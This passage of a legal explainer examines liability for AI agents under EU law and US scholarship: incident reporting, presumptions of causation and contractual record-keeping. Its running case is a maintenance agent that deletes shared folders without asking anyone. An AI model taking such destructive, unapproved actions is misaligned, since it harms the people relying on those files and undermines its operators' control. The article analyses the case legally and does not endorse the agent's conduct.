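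Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" covers harms that pass through other people's systems. The provider has to report once it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, so it can't wait until it has the proof a court would require. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or the user learns of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure.

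These duties probably wouldn't apply to the maintenance agent. Clearing disk space isn't among the act's high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring, and late payments alone would hardly count as a serious incident. Even for a high-risk agent, the 15 days would start only when the provider or the company learned of the incident, which here was when the partner complained.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The delay also affects liability, because the product liability directive's preamble treats a missing logging function as grounds for presuming a defect only where the law requires the function.

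### The proposal that would have covered the partner

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes. Unlike the product liability directive, it would have covered firms as well as individuals, and any damage that national law compensates. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

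The proposal would have helped the partner less than its scope suggests. Its disclosure rules applied only to high-risk systems. It presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did or failed to do, such as between the company's poor supervision and the agent's deletion. The partner would still have had to prove that the deletion made the payments late, which is the harder link to prove here.

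### An American approach based on conduct

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the American scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs have no intentions for a court to examine, so the law should judge them by objective standards such as reasonable care. They say the people and companies that design and use these programs should be responsible for the risks, much as employers are responsible for their staff.

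In the case of the deleted folder, a court using this approach would consider whether a reasonable company would let an agent delete shared folders without asking anyone. This objective standard of care applies to the company that used the agent, which the EU directive mostly doesn't cover. But showing that the company fell short of the standard wouldn't prove causation, so the partner would still need the records.

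### Paying for harms somebody else caused

The strongest argument for presuming causation is that the maker knows far more about how its product works than the injured person does. If the injured person always had to prove causation, makers would escape liability in the cases where their products are hardest to understand. A rebuttable presumption also gives the maker a reason to keep records that might clear it.

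In Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, lawyers at Jones Day object that the presumptions might significantly erode the claimant's burden of proof in practice. A maker could then pay for damage it never caused. Suppose 100 people each lose private files worth $2,000. A defective agent deleted the files in 60 cases, and somebody else had already removed them in the other 40, but the evidence looks the same in all 100. Suppose too that the court accepts 60% as "likely".

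| Rule | The maker pays | Of this, for losses it did not cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants must convince the court, with no presumption | $0 | $0 |
| The court presumes causation, and no listings exist | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| The court presumes causation, and listings clear the maker in 40 cases | $120,000 | $0 |
| Each claimant receives 60% of the loss | $120,000 | $48,000 |

The objection leaves out the 60 people who, without a presumption, would go uncompensated for $120,000 of damage that the agent did cause. It is much weaker if folder listings exist, because the presumption then makes the right party pay. It is strongest when only another organisation could have made the listings, because the threat of paying can't induce a maker to keep records of a folder it has no access to. The maker could, however, design its agent to list every folder before deleting it.

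The last row resembles a rule that California's Supreme Court adopted in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The claimant's mother had taken a harmful drug while pregnant with her, and the claimant couldn't tell which company had made it. The court let her recover from the manufacturers according to their shares of the market. The total in the table is correct, but 60 people receive too little and 40 receive money for losses the agent didn't cause. Using the rule here would also extend it, because *Sindell* divided the damage among companies that had all sold the drug, whereas the other suspect in the folder case may be the employee's own colleague.

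The cost of the procedure is also disputed. At an April 2026 hearing, summarised in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce warned that the German bill protected trade secrets too weakly and could make products more expensive. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University, expected disclosure to prevent some lawsuits, because a maker with good evidence would show it early to deter a claimant with a hopeless case.

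The partner firm gets none of these presumptions, but it could negotiate one. Its contract with the company could require a listing before every deletion in a shared folder. If the company couldn't produce the listing, both sides would have to treat the deletion as the reason the file was missing. The company could still rebut that presumption by proving otherwise, but it would have a financial reason to make its agent keep the record.
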